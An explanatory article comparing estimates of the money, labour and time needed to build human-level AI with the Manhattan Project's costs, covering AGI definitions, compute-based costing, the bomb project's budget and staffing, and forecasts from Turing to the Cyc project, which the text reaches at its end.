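# The cost and time needed to build a human-level AI, compared with the Manhattan Project

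## What does it mean to estimate the cost of building a human-level AI?

A human-level AI is a computer system that can do the full range of intellectual work a person can do. Since the 2000s most researchers have called it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and the two terms mean the same thing unless an author distinguishes them. Since 1950 researchers have tried to estimate how many people, how much money and how many years it would take to build one. Their estimates range from a handful of programmers with a few million dollars to a national effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

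Much of that range reflects real disagreement about how hard the problem is, but some of it comes from people estimating the cost of different things. An estimate depends on how capable the machine has to be, what its builders already have for free, and which expenses are counted. Many estimates also assumed funding that never arrived.

### How capable the machine has to be

At the low end, some researchers have aimed to build a machine with roughly the mind of a toddler and then teach it as one teaches a child. This keeps the initial cost low, but the cost of an adult-level system would also include the teaching.

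Most current definitions compare AI with an adult, but they differ on which adult. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the bar at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI models against that standard. It takes ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human cognition, gives each a weight of 10%, and tests the models with adapted versions of the tests psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

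Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this target from what they call economy-level AI, which would also need the specialised know-how that employers pay for. OpenAI's founding charter sets a similar economic target, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). A well-known survey of AI researchers went further and asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That definition includes running costs, so a machine that drafts contracts better than a lawyer but at twice the lawyer's hourly rate would not qualify.

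Small changes in wording greatly change the answers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that in that 2023 survey, the median date for machines that could do every task was 2047, while full automation of labour did not reach even odds until 2116. AI has since advanced faster than most forecasts, so the dates themselves deserve little weight. Still, the 69-year gap between two descriptions of much the same achievement is a reason for caution when comparing estimates.

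The heads of AI companies differ just as widely on what counts as AGI. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared in early 2026 that AGI had been achieved, using a modest definition under which an AI agent need only make a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including the ability to produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art. He also includes physical skill, in remarks that Marcus (2026) transcribes and endorses in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*.

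A rough calculation shows how much the cost could depend on the definition of human-level AI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including its exceptional achievements. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the past decade. If that pace continued, which is far from certain, yearly spending would be about 16 times higher three years after minimal AGI (2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5) and more than 200 times higher after six.

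### Whether anyone has already built one

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thinks AGI has arrived. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said of GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026. Huang agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither executive named a definition or a test, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, Legg called such declarations premature that same month and stood by a forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028.

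More testing will not necessarily end the argument. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, the same model, Astra, scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The test's makers say that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and the economic one was inconclusive without evidence that machines were replacing labour.

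Other researchers would put the date years earlier. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that the first large language models were already general, though clumsy, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that this reasoning treats how general a system is separately from how well it performs. On this view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while an early language model was general but weak.

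If Brockman is right, the spending up to September 2026 is the full cost of building a human-level AI. If Legg is right, it is only part of the cost, and nobody knows what fraction. Either way, it is the cost of one method, and a different method might have cost less, as advocates of small teams have maintained.

### What the builders get for nothing

Building an AI entirely from scratch would mean designing the learning method, writing all the software, manufacturing the computers and producing the data. No project has done this. Every team relies on decades of published research, existing programming tools, chips from an industry that grew up serving other customers, and a vast amount of text that the public put on the internet for other reasons. Estimates normally leave out what all of this cost to produce. That is reasonable when estimating how much money a team has to raise, but it understates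 what human-level AI costs the world.

An estimate also means little without a date, because the hardware and methods a project inherits improve every year. Genewein and colleagues report that the amount of calculation a dollar buys has risen about 1.5 times a year for six decades, which compounds to a factor of nearly 58 over ten years. Better methods have also cut the calculation needed to reach a fixed level of performance by a factor of about three each year. Together, the two trends divide the cost of repeating a result by about 4.5 each year, so a result that cost $100 million would cost a little over $1 million three years later. Genewein and colleagues stress that these rates are uncertain. The rates also describe the cost of repeating something that already works, which excludes the failed attempts its first developers paid for.

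In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a 2020 paper on when a crash programme for AGI would make sense, Levin and Maas describe an extreme case in which existing computers and software already have the capacity for general intelligence and lack only one idea, perhaps from mathematics or neuroscience. If the idea cost almost nothing to apply, whoever found it could build AGI practically for free. Levin and Maas think this unlikely, since the big scientific projects they use for comparison all needed large-scale engineering. Still, the case shows that a cost estimate can be accurate but very small if it covers only the last step and leaves out the earlier work that other people paid for.

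### Compute, FLOP and training runs

Many older estimates measure labour in person-years (the work of one person for one year). Recent ones more often start from compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system.

A modern AI model is a list of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. The numbers start out random. During a training run, software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then usually add rounds of training in which software or people score the model's attempts at whole tasks.

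All this comes down to additions and multiplications. One such step on a pair of numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and researchers measure a training run by its total. (The similar-looking "FLOP per second" is the speed of a chip. The two relate as miles do to miles per hour.)

Analysts convert FLOP into dollars by dividing the FLOP a training run needs by the number a chip performs per second, then multiplying the resulting chip time by the rental price. To use made-up round numbers, if a run needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) and a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> per second in practice, the run takes 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or roughly 700,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $1.4 million, and a thousand chips working together would finish in a month. This estimate covers only the machine time for one run, which is a common source of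 confusion.

### Which bills count

Suppose a laboratory releases a successful model that cost 10 units of money to train. Over the preceding three years, the laboratory had also spent 90 units on salaries, data, earlier models and failed training runs. In the same period, its competitors spent 900 units on their own projects. Some of those projects produced nothing useful, and others led to published findings that the laboratory used.

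| Boundary | What it includes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final-run cost | The one training run that produced the released model | 10 |
| Programme cost | The final run, plus the laboratory's staff, data, equipment, earlier models and failures | 100 |
| Industry-wide spending | The laboratory's whole programme, plus its competitors' | 1,000 |

All three figures are correct. The final-run cost of 10 is roughly what a competent rival who already knew what to do would pay to repeat the last step. An investor considering a new laboratory needs the programme cost, because nobody knows beforehand which run will succeed. Industry-wide spending is what society spent before somebody succeeded, and is the natural figure if success was partly luck and a funder could not have picked the winner.

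People switch between these boundaries without noticing. Levin and Maas cite an estimate of $12 million for the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which is a final-run cost. A year earlier, Microsoft had committed $1 billion to OpenAI over several years, an amount more than 80 times as large and much closer in kind to a programme cost. The usual figure for the Manhattan Project, about $2 billion in 1940s dollars, is also a programme cost, which includes dead ends and factories. Comparing it with the final-run cost of an AI model makes the bomb look far more expensive relative to AI than it was.

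### Estimates with an "if" in them

Many of the best-known estimates take the form "human-level AI in N years, if someone provides M dollars." These conditional estimates are much harder to check than plain predictions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of actual progress and found that nearly all of them, including expert forecasters and AI researchers, had expected too little. Todd could do this because the forecasters had said what would happen by a date that had since passed. If a researcher promises a result in ten years for $50 million and nobody provides the money, the claim is still untested ten years later.

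Partial funding is hardly more informative. If a team receives a third of the money, four years late, and then fails, it can fairly say that no one ever tried its plan. To judge the estimate, an outsider would need to know how much progress the team expected at different budgets, which a single cost and a single time don't show.

An estimate usually also depends on the science being ready, though its author may not state this condition. Levin and Maas argue that even if the United States had spent 40% of its national income on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no atomic bomb by 1935, because physicists had not yet broken the problem into parts that engineers could work on side by side. They call the stage when such a breakdown exists the runway. Extra money achieves little before then, so anyone who estimates "N years for M dollars" is also claiming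 that the runway has begun.

From 1983 to 1993 DARPA, the American military's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, trying to build what Levin and Maas say we would now call AGI. The initiative failed to build it, and they conclude that DARPA had misjudged how mature the science was. This counts against the idea that a budget of that size was sufficient in the 1980s. It is much weaker evidence against a rival plan with a different method, because the plan's author can answer that DARPA funded the wrong method.

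Conditional estimates often come from the people asking for the money, who have a reason to name a sum that a funder might conceivably pay. The estimates could still be right, but this motive makes the headline numbers less reliable, so they deserve less attention than the steps behind them. Other people may since have funded and tried some of those steps.

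## How much did the Manhattan Project cost, and what did the money buy?

The Manhattan Project had cost the American government about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, and $2.2 billion by the end of 1946, just before a civilian agency took it over. Most of the money went on factories. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for about 4%.

Early estimates were far too low. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a history by the Department of Energy's chief historian, reports that in November 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee thought separating enough uranium for a bomb would cost $50 million to $100 million. The three plants that did the separating cost about $1 billion. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a report for Congress, gives another early estimate of about $148 million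 for 1942 to 1944. Actual spending in those years was $1.3 billion, nearly nine times as much. The people who made these estimates were capable and largely understood the basic physics, which is some reason to expect large errors in estimates for human-level AI.

### From approval to Hiroshima

The hard part was getting the explosive material. Uranium-235 can sustain the chain reaction that a bomb needs, but it makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. More than 99% is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the reaction. The two are chemically identical, so engineers had to separate them physically, using their slight difference in weight. Gosling reports that a single 1940 laboratory instrument would have taken 27,000 years to separate one gram, and a bomb needed kilograms. The alternative was plutonium, which forms from uranium-238 in a nuclear reactor, but nobody had built a working reactor until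 December 1942.

In May 1942 the project's scientific leaders compared four ways of making the material for a bomb. They could not tell which was best, so they recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible. In September the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge. Two months later Groves and the project's governing committee dropped one method, the centrifuge, because its parts kept failing. They decided to build full-scale plants for the other three without building pilot plants first. On 1 December Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works, one day before physicists in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. President Roosevelt approved the whole programme on 28 December.

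Yearly spending closely follows this schedule. The figures come from the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the plants. Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, reproduced them in a comment on Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013).

| Year | Spending (wartime dollars) | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 (from August) | $16 million | Research, site purchases, final approval in December |
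| 1943 | $345 million | Construction of the main plants |
| 1944 | $939 million | End of most construction, troubled start of production |
| 1945 | $610 million | Full production, first test in July, two bombs used in August |
| 1946 | $281 million | Post-war running costs |

Monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944. By the end of July 1945, a few days before the bombing of Hiroshima, the project had spent about $1.7 billion.

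Skipping the pilot plants saved time but caused expensive problems. At the electromagnetic plant, which used huge magnets to separate the two kinds of uranium, vacuum tanks leaked and magnet coils shorted out. Groves shut the first unit down in December 1943, and the first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

### Where the money went

The most detailed breakdown of the Manhattan Project's cost covers spending through the end of 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists the cost of each site, and the historian Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculates their shares of the total.

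| Item | Purpose | Cost (wartime dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Separating uranium | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Special materials | Uranium ore, graphite, fluorine and others | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing the bombs | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | Work outside the main sites | $70 million | 4% |
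| Government overhead | Administration | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | A reserve method for the reactors | $27 million | 1% |
| Total | | $1,890 million | 100% |

The Manhattan Project spent 73% of its money on "plant", which Wellerstein takes to mean construction and other one-off purchases, and the rest on operations. Los Alamos, the separate research budget and the experimental laboratory at Oak Ridge together accounted for about 9% of the total. That share overstates spending on science, because half of the Los Alamos money went on plant. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that scientists alone could not have produced the atomic bomb.

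Most of the money bought a production system that could go on making bombs after the war. Brookings divides the cost up to August 1945 by the four bombs produced and gets $5 billion each in 1996 dollars, but this charges the whole cost of the factories to the first four bombs. The nearest equivalent to the cost of an AI model's final training run is the cost of making one more bomb, which Wellerstein says nobody really kept track of.

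Some inputs never appeared in the budget. Martin and Halina point out in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the project drew on about half a century of published atomic and nuclear physics. When copper ran short, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets. The Army Air Forces paid separately to modify the bombers and train their crews. Oak Ridge also needed a great deal of electricity, though probably less than is usually claimed. Gosling puts its use at one-seventh of all the power produced in the country, while Wellerstein cites records found by the physicist Cameron Reed that suggest about 0.9%.

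### Paying for several routes at once

By the end of 1945 the government had spent $512 million on gaseous diffusion, $478 million on the electromagnetic plant, $390 million on plutonium at Hanford and $16 million on thermal diffusion. Gaseous diffusion pumps uranium gas through barriers with microscopic holes, while thermal diffusion separates uranium by heating one side of a column and cooling the other. The project's leaders passed over thermal diffusion in 1942, but Groves returned to it in 1944 after Oppenheimer heard that a Navy physicist was making progress.

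The plan had been to back several methods and see which one worked, but neither of the big uranium plants worked well enough alone. The builders of the gaseous diffusion plant went more than a year without making a usable barrier, and Groves cut the plant's task from full to partial enrichment, leaving the electromagnetic plant to finish the enrichment. The uranium methods ended up as successive stages of one production line.

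The separate plutonium route also succeeded. The test bomb of July 1945 and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium, while the Hiroshima bomb used uranium. In hindsight, the United States could have had an atomic bomb by the same summer from plutonium alone, and leaving out the three uranium plants would have cut the cost by more than half.

The project could not have saved the money by choosing one method at the start, because nobody could have known then which would work. *The Manhattan Project* recounts that in the summer of 1944 the electromagnetic plant kept breaking down, the diffusion plant still had no suitable barrier and Hanford was short of usable uranium fuel. Most of the construction was over by then. An estimate that covered only the plutonium route would have been less than half of the programme's actual cost, even if every figure in it had been right. Cost estimates for AI have the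 same weakness if they assume the builders will choose the right method at the start.

### How many people worked on it

The project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944, or about 0.2% of the American labour force. Less than two years earlier, it had existed mainly on paper. Turnover was high because the work was hard and the living conditions were poor. In an average month, a fifth of the construction workers at Hanford left. Wellerstein estimates from hiring records that about half a million people, or roughly one American in 250, worked on the project before the end of the war.

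Los Alamos had a couple of thousand people at most. Employment across the whole project peaked at 125,310, so total labour over the three years before Hiroshima was at most about 376,000 person-years, and the true number is a good deal lower. The same reasoning gives Los Alamos at most about 5,000 person-years. These totals leave out the people who made equipment for the project in other companies' factories.

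### What $2 billion would be today

There are two common ways to convert the cost, and they give very different answers.

Adjusting for inflation shows what the same purchases would cost now. Stine uses a general price index for the American economy and gets $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Prices have risen by roughly half since then, so the equivalent in 2026 is a little over $30 billion. Wellerstein uses an index of production labour costs, because so much of the work was construction, and gets $30 billion in 2012 dollars for spending to the end of 1945 only. That would be more than $40 billion today. About $30 billion is a fair round number, though it is at the low end of the range.

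Converting the cost by share of GDP shows how large the project was relative to the economy. Spending in 1944 was about 0.4% of that year's GDP. (Stine gives the same share but names 1946 as the peak year, which is inconsistent with the yearly accounts.) In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) calculate that 0.4% of American GDP was about $122 billion in 2025. Levin and Maas put the same share at about $80 billion in 2020, when GDP was smaller.

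The $30 billion figure covers the whole project, while the $122 billion figure it is often compared with covers one year. To make the two methods comparable, the table uses the general price index and scales up Berg and Ho's figure to cover the whole project.

| | Peak year (1944) | Whole project (1942–46) |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime dollars | $0.94 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Converted by prices | about $14 billion | a little over $30 billion |
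| Converted by share of GDP | about $122 billion | about $285 billion |

The GDP method gives a figure nearly nine times as large because the American economy, adjusted for inflation, is now about nine times the size it was in 1944.

The price conversion is the right one for comparing a company's or laboratory's resources with those Groves had. A company with $30 billion could buy roughly the same amount of labour, concrete and machinery, although that sum is now only about 0.1% of American GDP. The GDP conversion is better for estimating how much a government might spend if it cared about AI as much as Roosevelt's government cared about the bomb. That estimate still needs caution, because the United States was fighting a world war and had already shifted much of its economy to military use. The bomb took only about 1% of federal spending in the peak year, and Brookings puts its cost up to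 August 1945 at less than a third of what the country spent on tanks.

### Apollo and other large projects

The Apollo programme cost $19.4 billion between 1960 and 1973, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars. Adjusted for inflation, it cost more than four times as much as the Manhattan Project, but the government spread the spending over 14 years instead of five.

Published figures for Apollo's peak share of GDP differ by a factor of two. Levin and Maas give about 0.4%, as does Stine, while Berg and Ho give about 0.8%. The main reason is that the lower figure covers only Apollo and the higher one covers all of NASA. In 1966, the peak year, NASA received $4.5 billion, of which $3.0 billion went to Apollo. On these numbers, all of NASA comes to only about 0.6% of GDP, so Berg and Ho probably also used a higher figure for the agency's budget. The 0.4% figure is the right one to compare with the Manhattan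 Project because it covers a single crash programme, and it makes the two projects about equal at their peaks.

Levin and Maas also give the average yearly costs of several civilian projects, which appear below with Stine's averages for the two government programmes. Stine's figures are in 2008 dollars and most of the others are in more recent dollars, so small differences mean little.

| Project | Length | Average cost per year |
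|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | 10 years | $11–15 billion |
| Apollo programme | 14 years | $7 billion |
| Manhattan Project | 5 years | $4 billion |
| ITER, an experimental fusion reactor | 12 years (projected) | just under $2 billion |
| Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator | about 10 years | $475 million |
| Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA | 13 years | $400 million |
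| LIGO, which detects gravitational waves | 19 years | under $33 million |

Levin and Maas compare the civilian projects with a new Manhattan Project at $80 billion a year, which is 40 times the yearly cost of ITER. But the $80 billion is based on the Manhattan Project's peak year, scaled up by GDP, while the civilian figures are averages in ordinary dollars. Adjusted for inflation instead and averaged over its life, the Manhattan Project cost two or three times as much per year as ITER, and less than the space station. ITER's projected total of nearly $24 billion is not far below the Manhattan Project's $30 billion, though several countries share ITER's cost.

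The Manhattan Project was unusual because one government spent the money so quickly, and on methods that nobody had shown would work. Martin and Halina doubt that a peacetime government would do the same. Their example is the Superconducting Super Collider, an American particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993 after its expected cost reached $12 billion, or about $1.4 billion in wartime dollars.

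## What did AI researchers estimate and spend between 1950 and 2000?

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing estimated that about sixty programmers, working for fifty years, could write a program able to pass for a person in a typed conversation. That total of 3,000 person-years is less than the upper limit of about 5,000 for Los Alamos and roughly 1% of the labour of the whole Manhattan Project. Over the following decades other researchers estimated costs of $100 million or more and times ranging from a few years to five centuries. Few of them described a plan in enough detail to test their estimates. The main exception is Cyc, an American project that began in 1984 and used about 2,000 person-years without reaching its goal.

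### Turing's sixty programmers

Turing's target was his imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected the hardware to be good enough, because parts of the computers of 1950 already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, which left a wide margin for inefficiency. He thought the main problem was programming, so he estimated the labour from how much code people would have to write.

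Turing started with the brain's storage capacity, which estimates put between 10<sup>10</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits (ones and zeros). He favoured the low end, supposed that visual memories took up most of the space, and said he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10<sup>9</sup> digits, which is half the size of the Encyclopaedia Britannica by his count. He was writing about a thousand digits of program a day, so 10<sup>9</sup> digits would take a million working days. Sixty people could do that in fifty years if each worked 333 days a year. At a more normal 250 days, it would take eighty people.

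Turing's estimate depends heavily on the storage figure. At 10<sup>15</sup> digits, the same arithmetic gives 3 billion person-years, more than a year's work for everyone alive in 1950. The estimate also leaves no time for mistakes, since Turing assumed that no work "went into the wastepaper basket".

In the same paper, Turing proposed a faster method: programmers could write a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then teach it. He hoped that a newborn's mind has "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the program would be short. He expected the teaching to take about as much work as teaching a human child. The first child machine would probably learn badly, so researchers would have to try several and compare them. This resembles evolution, but an experimenter could go faster by tracing a weakness to its cause.

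Turing had already taught one child machine a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success. He thought teaching by reward and punishment alone would be slow, because each one gives the machine very little information, so he suggested also giving it orders in a symbolic language. He gave no cost for any of this. He could estimate how long the enormous job of writing an adult mind by hand would take. The child machine might take far less work, but nobody knew how many attempts it would need.

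### From a summer at Dartmouth to "five to 500 years"

Five years later, four American researchers asked for much less. John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, led the writing of a proposal for a "Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence", which asked for ten people for two months, or less than two person-years. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of McCarthy (2024), he and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM persuaded Claude Shannon and Marvin Minsky to join them, and the proposal went to the Rockefeller Foundation in August 1955. Dejan AI, a blog that draws on the Rockefeller archives, reports that McCarthy requested $13,500 (a little over $160,000 in today's money) and that the foundation offered $7,500 for five weeks. An official wrote that the foundation preferred "a modest gamble".

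The proposers conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, but they expected only a "significant advance" from ten people working for a summer, not a human-level AI. The workshop produced no written report. In 2006 McCarthy said that it had fallen short of his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the remark in a review of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker.

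I. J. Good, a mathematician and codebreaker, put a price on human-level AI. In 1959 he imagined a machine good enough to design better machines, "say at a cost of $100,000,000", and guessed that a useful artificial brain was 13 to 30 years away. In 1962 he raised the cost to about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten, and gave 1978 as the date. That range of $50 million to $5 billion is very roughly $500 million to $50 billion in today's money, so only the top of it exceeds the Manhattan Project's cost of roughly $30 billion.

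Good reasoned from evolution. Life took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors were in human form for only about a million. He inferred that most of the difficulty lay in reaching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to a baby would cost many times more money but need little new invention, and spending a small percentage more would produce a baby Newton. People could then educate the machine and ask it to design its successor. The argument is a reason to expect the last steps to be easier than the first, but it doesn't produce a particular sum, and Good offered his figures only "for what it is worth". By 1970 he had moved his predicted date to about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

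By then McCarthy was running his own AI laboratory at Stanford with money from DARPA. In notes dated 30 December 1972, which he wrote to justify more of that money, he declined to give a definite forecast because researchers had not yet identified all the main problems. He wrote that at least one "major stroke of genius" was still missing. If one discovery was enough, human-level AI might follow within a few years, but if it required a long series of them, it could take far longer. He gave only a range of five to five hundred years. His estimate is more credible than most because people rarely admit such uncertainty in a request for funds.

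McCarthy later turned the same thought into a joke about resources, which people still repeat in several versions. The earliest version Muehlhauser could find is in a 1977 article, where McCarthy called for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and added that the Einsteins had to come first. He again gave a range of five to 500 years. Muehlhauser found no trace of that range in McCarthy's own words before 1977, but the 1972 notes show that he held the view nearly five years earlier. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the remark to 1978 and adds two Maxwells and five Faradays, but gives no source, so the 1977 wording is safer to quote.

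Taken literally, 0.3 of the Manhattan Project is about $660 million in wartime dollars. That is about $10 billion today after adjusting for inflation, or $85 billion as the same share of GDP. McCarthy did not mean the numbers seriously, but he did think that engineering money would achieve little until somebody had the ideas. Levin and Maas make the same point when they say that a crash programme needs a runway. The Manhattan Project itself came after half a century of published physics.

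McCarthy still held this view in 1984, when Johnson (1984) interviewed him for *The State of the Art* at a conference full of AI software salesmen. McCarthy said the field might need only one Einstein, but he thought it more likely that AI would resemble genetics, which took about a century to get from Mendel's experiments on peas to the discovery of the structure of DNA.

### How optimistic the early researchers were

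McCarthy had not always been so cautious. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Muehlhauser quotes, McCarthy founded the Stanford project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In 1957 another pioneer, Herbert Simon, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Minsky wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". People often cite such statements as proof that AI researchers always expect success in about twenty years.

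Muehlhauser checked the original texts and found that AI researchers were optimistic, especially from 1956 to 1973, but that later writers have exaggerated their optimism. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but he added that people would keep an economic advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving some kinds of unstructured problems and dealing with customers face to face. It is therefore unclear whether he was predicting human-level AI.

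A more famous quotation is probably worthless as evidence. In 1970 Life magazine reported that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The rest of the article also gives reason to doubt the quotation, since the journalist called Turing "Ronald" and imagined a robot roaming the moon for months when the real one could barely get down a straight corridor.

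Other researchers were sceptical at the time. Shannon, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, said at an event in 1961 that attempts to simulate thought had had only qualified success, and that pattern recognition and translation might need a different kind of computer. At the same event, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that he was underrating computers. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted", and asked how long he would have to wait for the achievements they were betting on.

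The best evidence of what the field as a whole believed is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in or near machine intelligence, on when computers would reach adult human level.

| Expected wait | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

Nearly three-quarters of the survey's respondents expected human-level AI to take more than twenty years, and the largest group expected more than fifty. The survey came late in the optimistic period, so researchers may have been more hopeful in 1960. But most early papers gave no date, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to publish a forecast, so the published predictions probably overstate how hopeful the field was.

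This bias also affects statistical studies of forecasts. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, and the experts' predictions were much like the amateurs'. Muehlhauser later examined 65 individual forecasts from a related collection and found that 46 came from three groups. Five were from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who gathered the forecasts had close ties to the futurists, so a different search might have found a different pattern. Five forecasts are also too few to show what a generation of scientists thought.

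These studies are about predicted dates and contain very little about money. They give good reason to distrust confident predictions of a date, but they can't show whether researchers usually underestimate the budget, because so few researchers estimated one.

### The government programmes of the 1980s

Spending on AI first became large in the 1980s, and most of it went to projects narrower than human-level AI. Companies had begun to make money from expert systems, which are programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. One expert system helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes.

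In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Its engineers set out to build machines that carried out many steps of logical deduction at once. They hoped these machines would understand speech, translate between languages and reason from large stores of knowledge. The project cost the Japanese government about $400 million, roughly $1 billion in today's money. The engineers built working parallel computers, but nothing that could converse or reason like a person. By the time the project ended in 1992, ordinary commercial chips were so fast that few customers wanted specialised machines. The government offered the software free to anyone.

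DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative was partly a response to Japan. It cost about $1 billion over ten years, less than a tenth of the Manhattan Project's cost after adjusting for inflation. DARPA built the programme around three military demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. It hoped that the same advances in chips and reasoning software would serve all three. DARPA did not manage to combine these technologies as planned, and it shifted its emphasis to faster computers.

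Levin and Maas treat Strategic Computing as an attempt at what people would now call AGI, but the record of forecasts makes that doubtful. Muehlhauser's collection has only three predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the level of the human brain and had little to do with expert systems. He concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about useful, narrow products. If he is right, Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation are evidence that spending $1 billion on the methods then available would not produce general intelligence, though nobody had seriously estimated that it would.

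In 1984, near the peak of the boom, researchers at a panel coined the phrase "AI winter" to warn of what would follow if expectations got too far ahead of results.

### Cyc: writing common sense down by hand

In response to Japan, American technology companies founded a research consortium in Texas, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). In 1984, MCC hired Douglas Lenat, a Stanford computer scientist who thought he knew why AI programs kept disappointing people.

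Lenat's own program, the Automated Mathematician, had rediscovered many results in basic arithmetic and then stopped producing new ones. Expert systems had a related weakness. *It Was Just Barely Doable*, a profile of Lenat, describes one that approved a car loan for an eighteen-year-old who claimed to have twenty years of job experience. The program had no rule for that case and lacked the ordinary knowledge to see that the claim was absurd. Lenat believed that people learn by connecting new facts to ones they already have, so a program that knows almost nothing can learn very little. He proposed to write down everything that newspaper writers expect their readers to know, such as the fact that people have to be awake to eat. After talking to Minsky and others, he estimated that this would cost tens of millions of dollars.

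In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) based their estimate on a one-volume desk encyclopedia, which has about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long. They assumed that one person could encode a paragraph a day, which they considered conservative. At 200 working days a year, that comes to 150 person-years, and they expected to need about a decade. The 150 person-years covered only the lightly trained staff who would enter most of the data. The researchers would first encode 1% of the articles and half of the common-sense knowledge themselves, more slowly, and they gave no total for that work.

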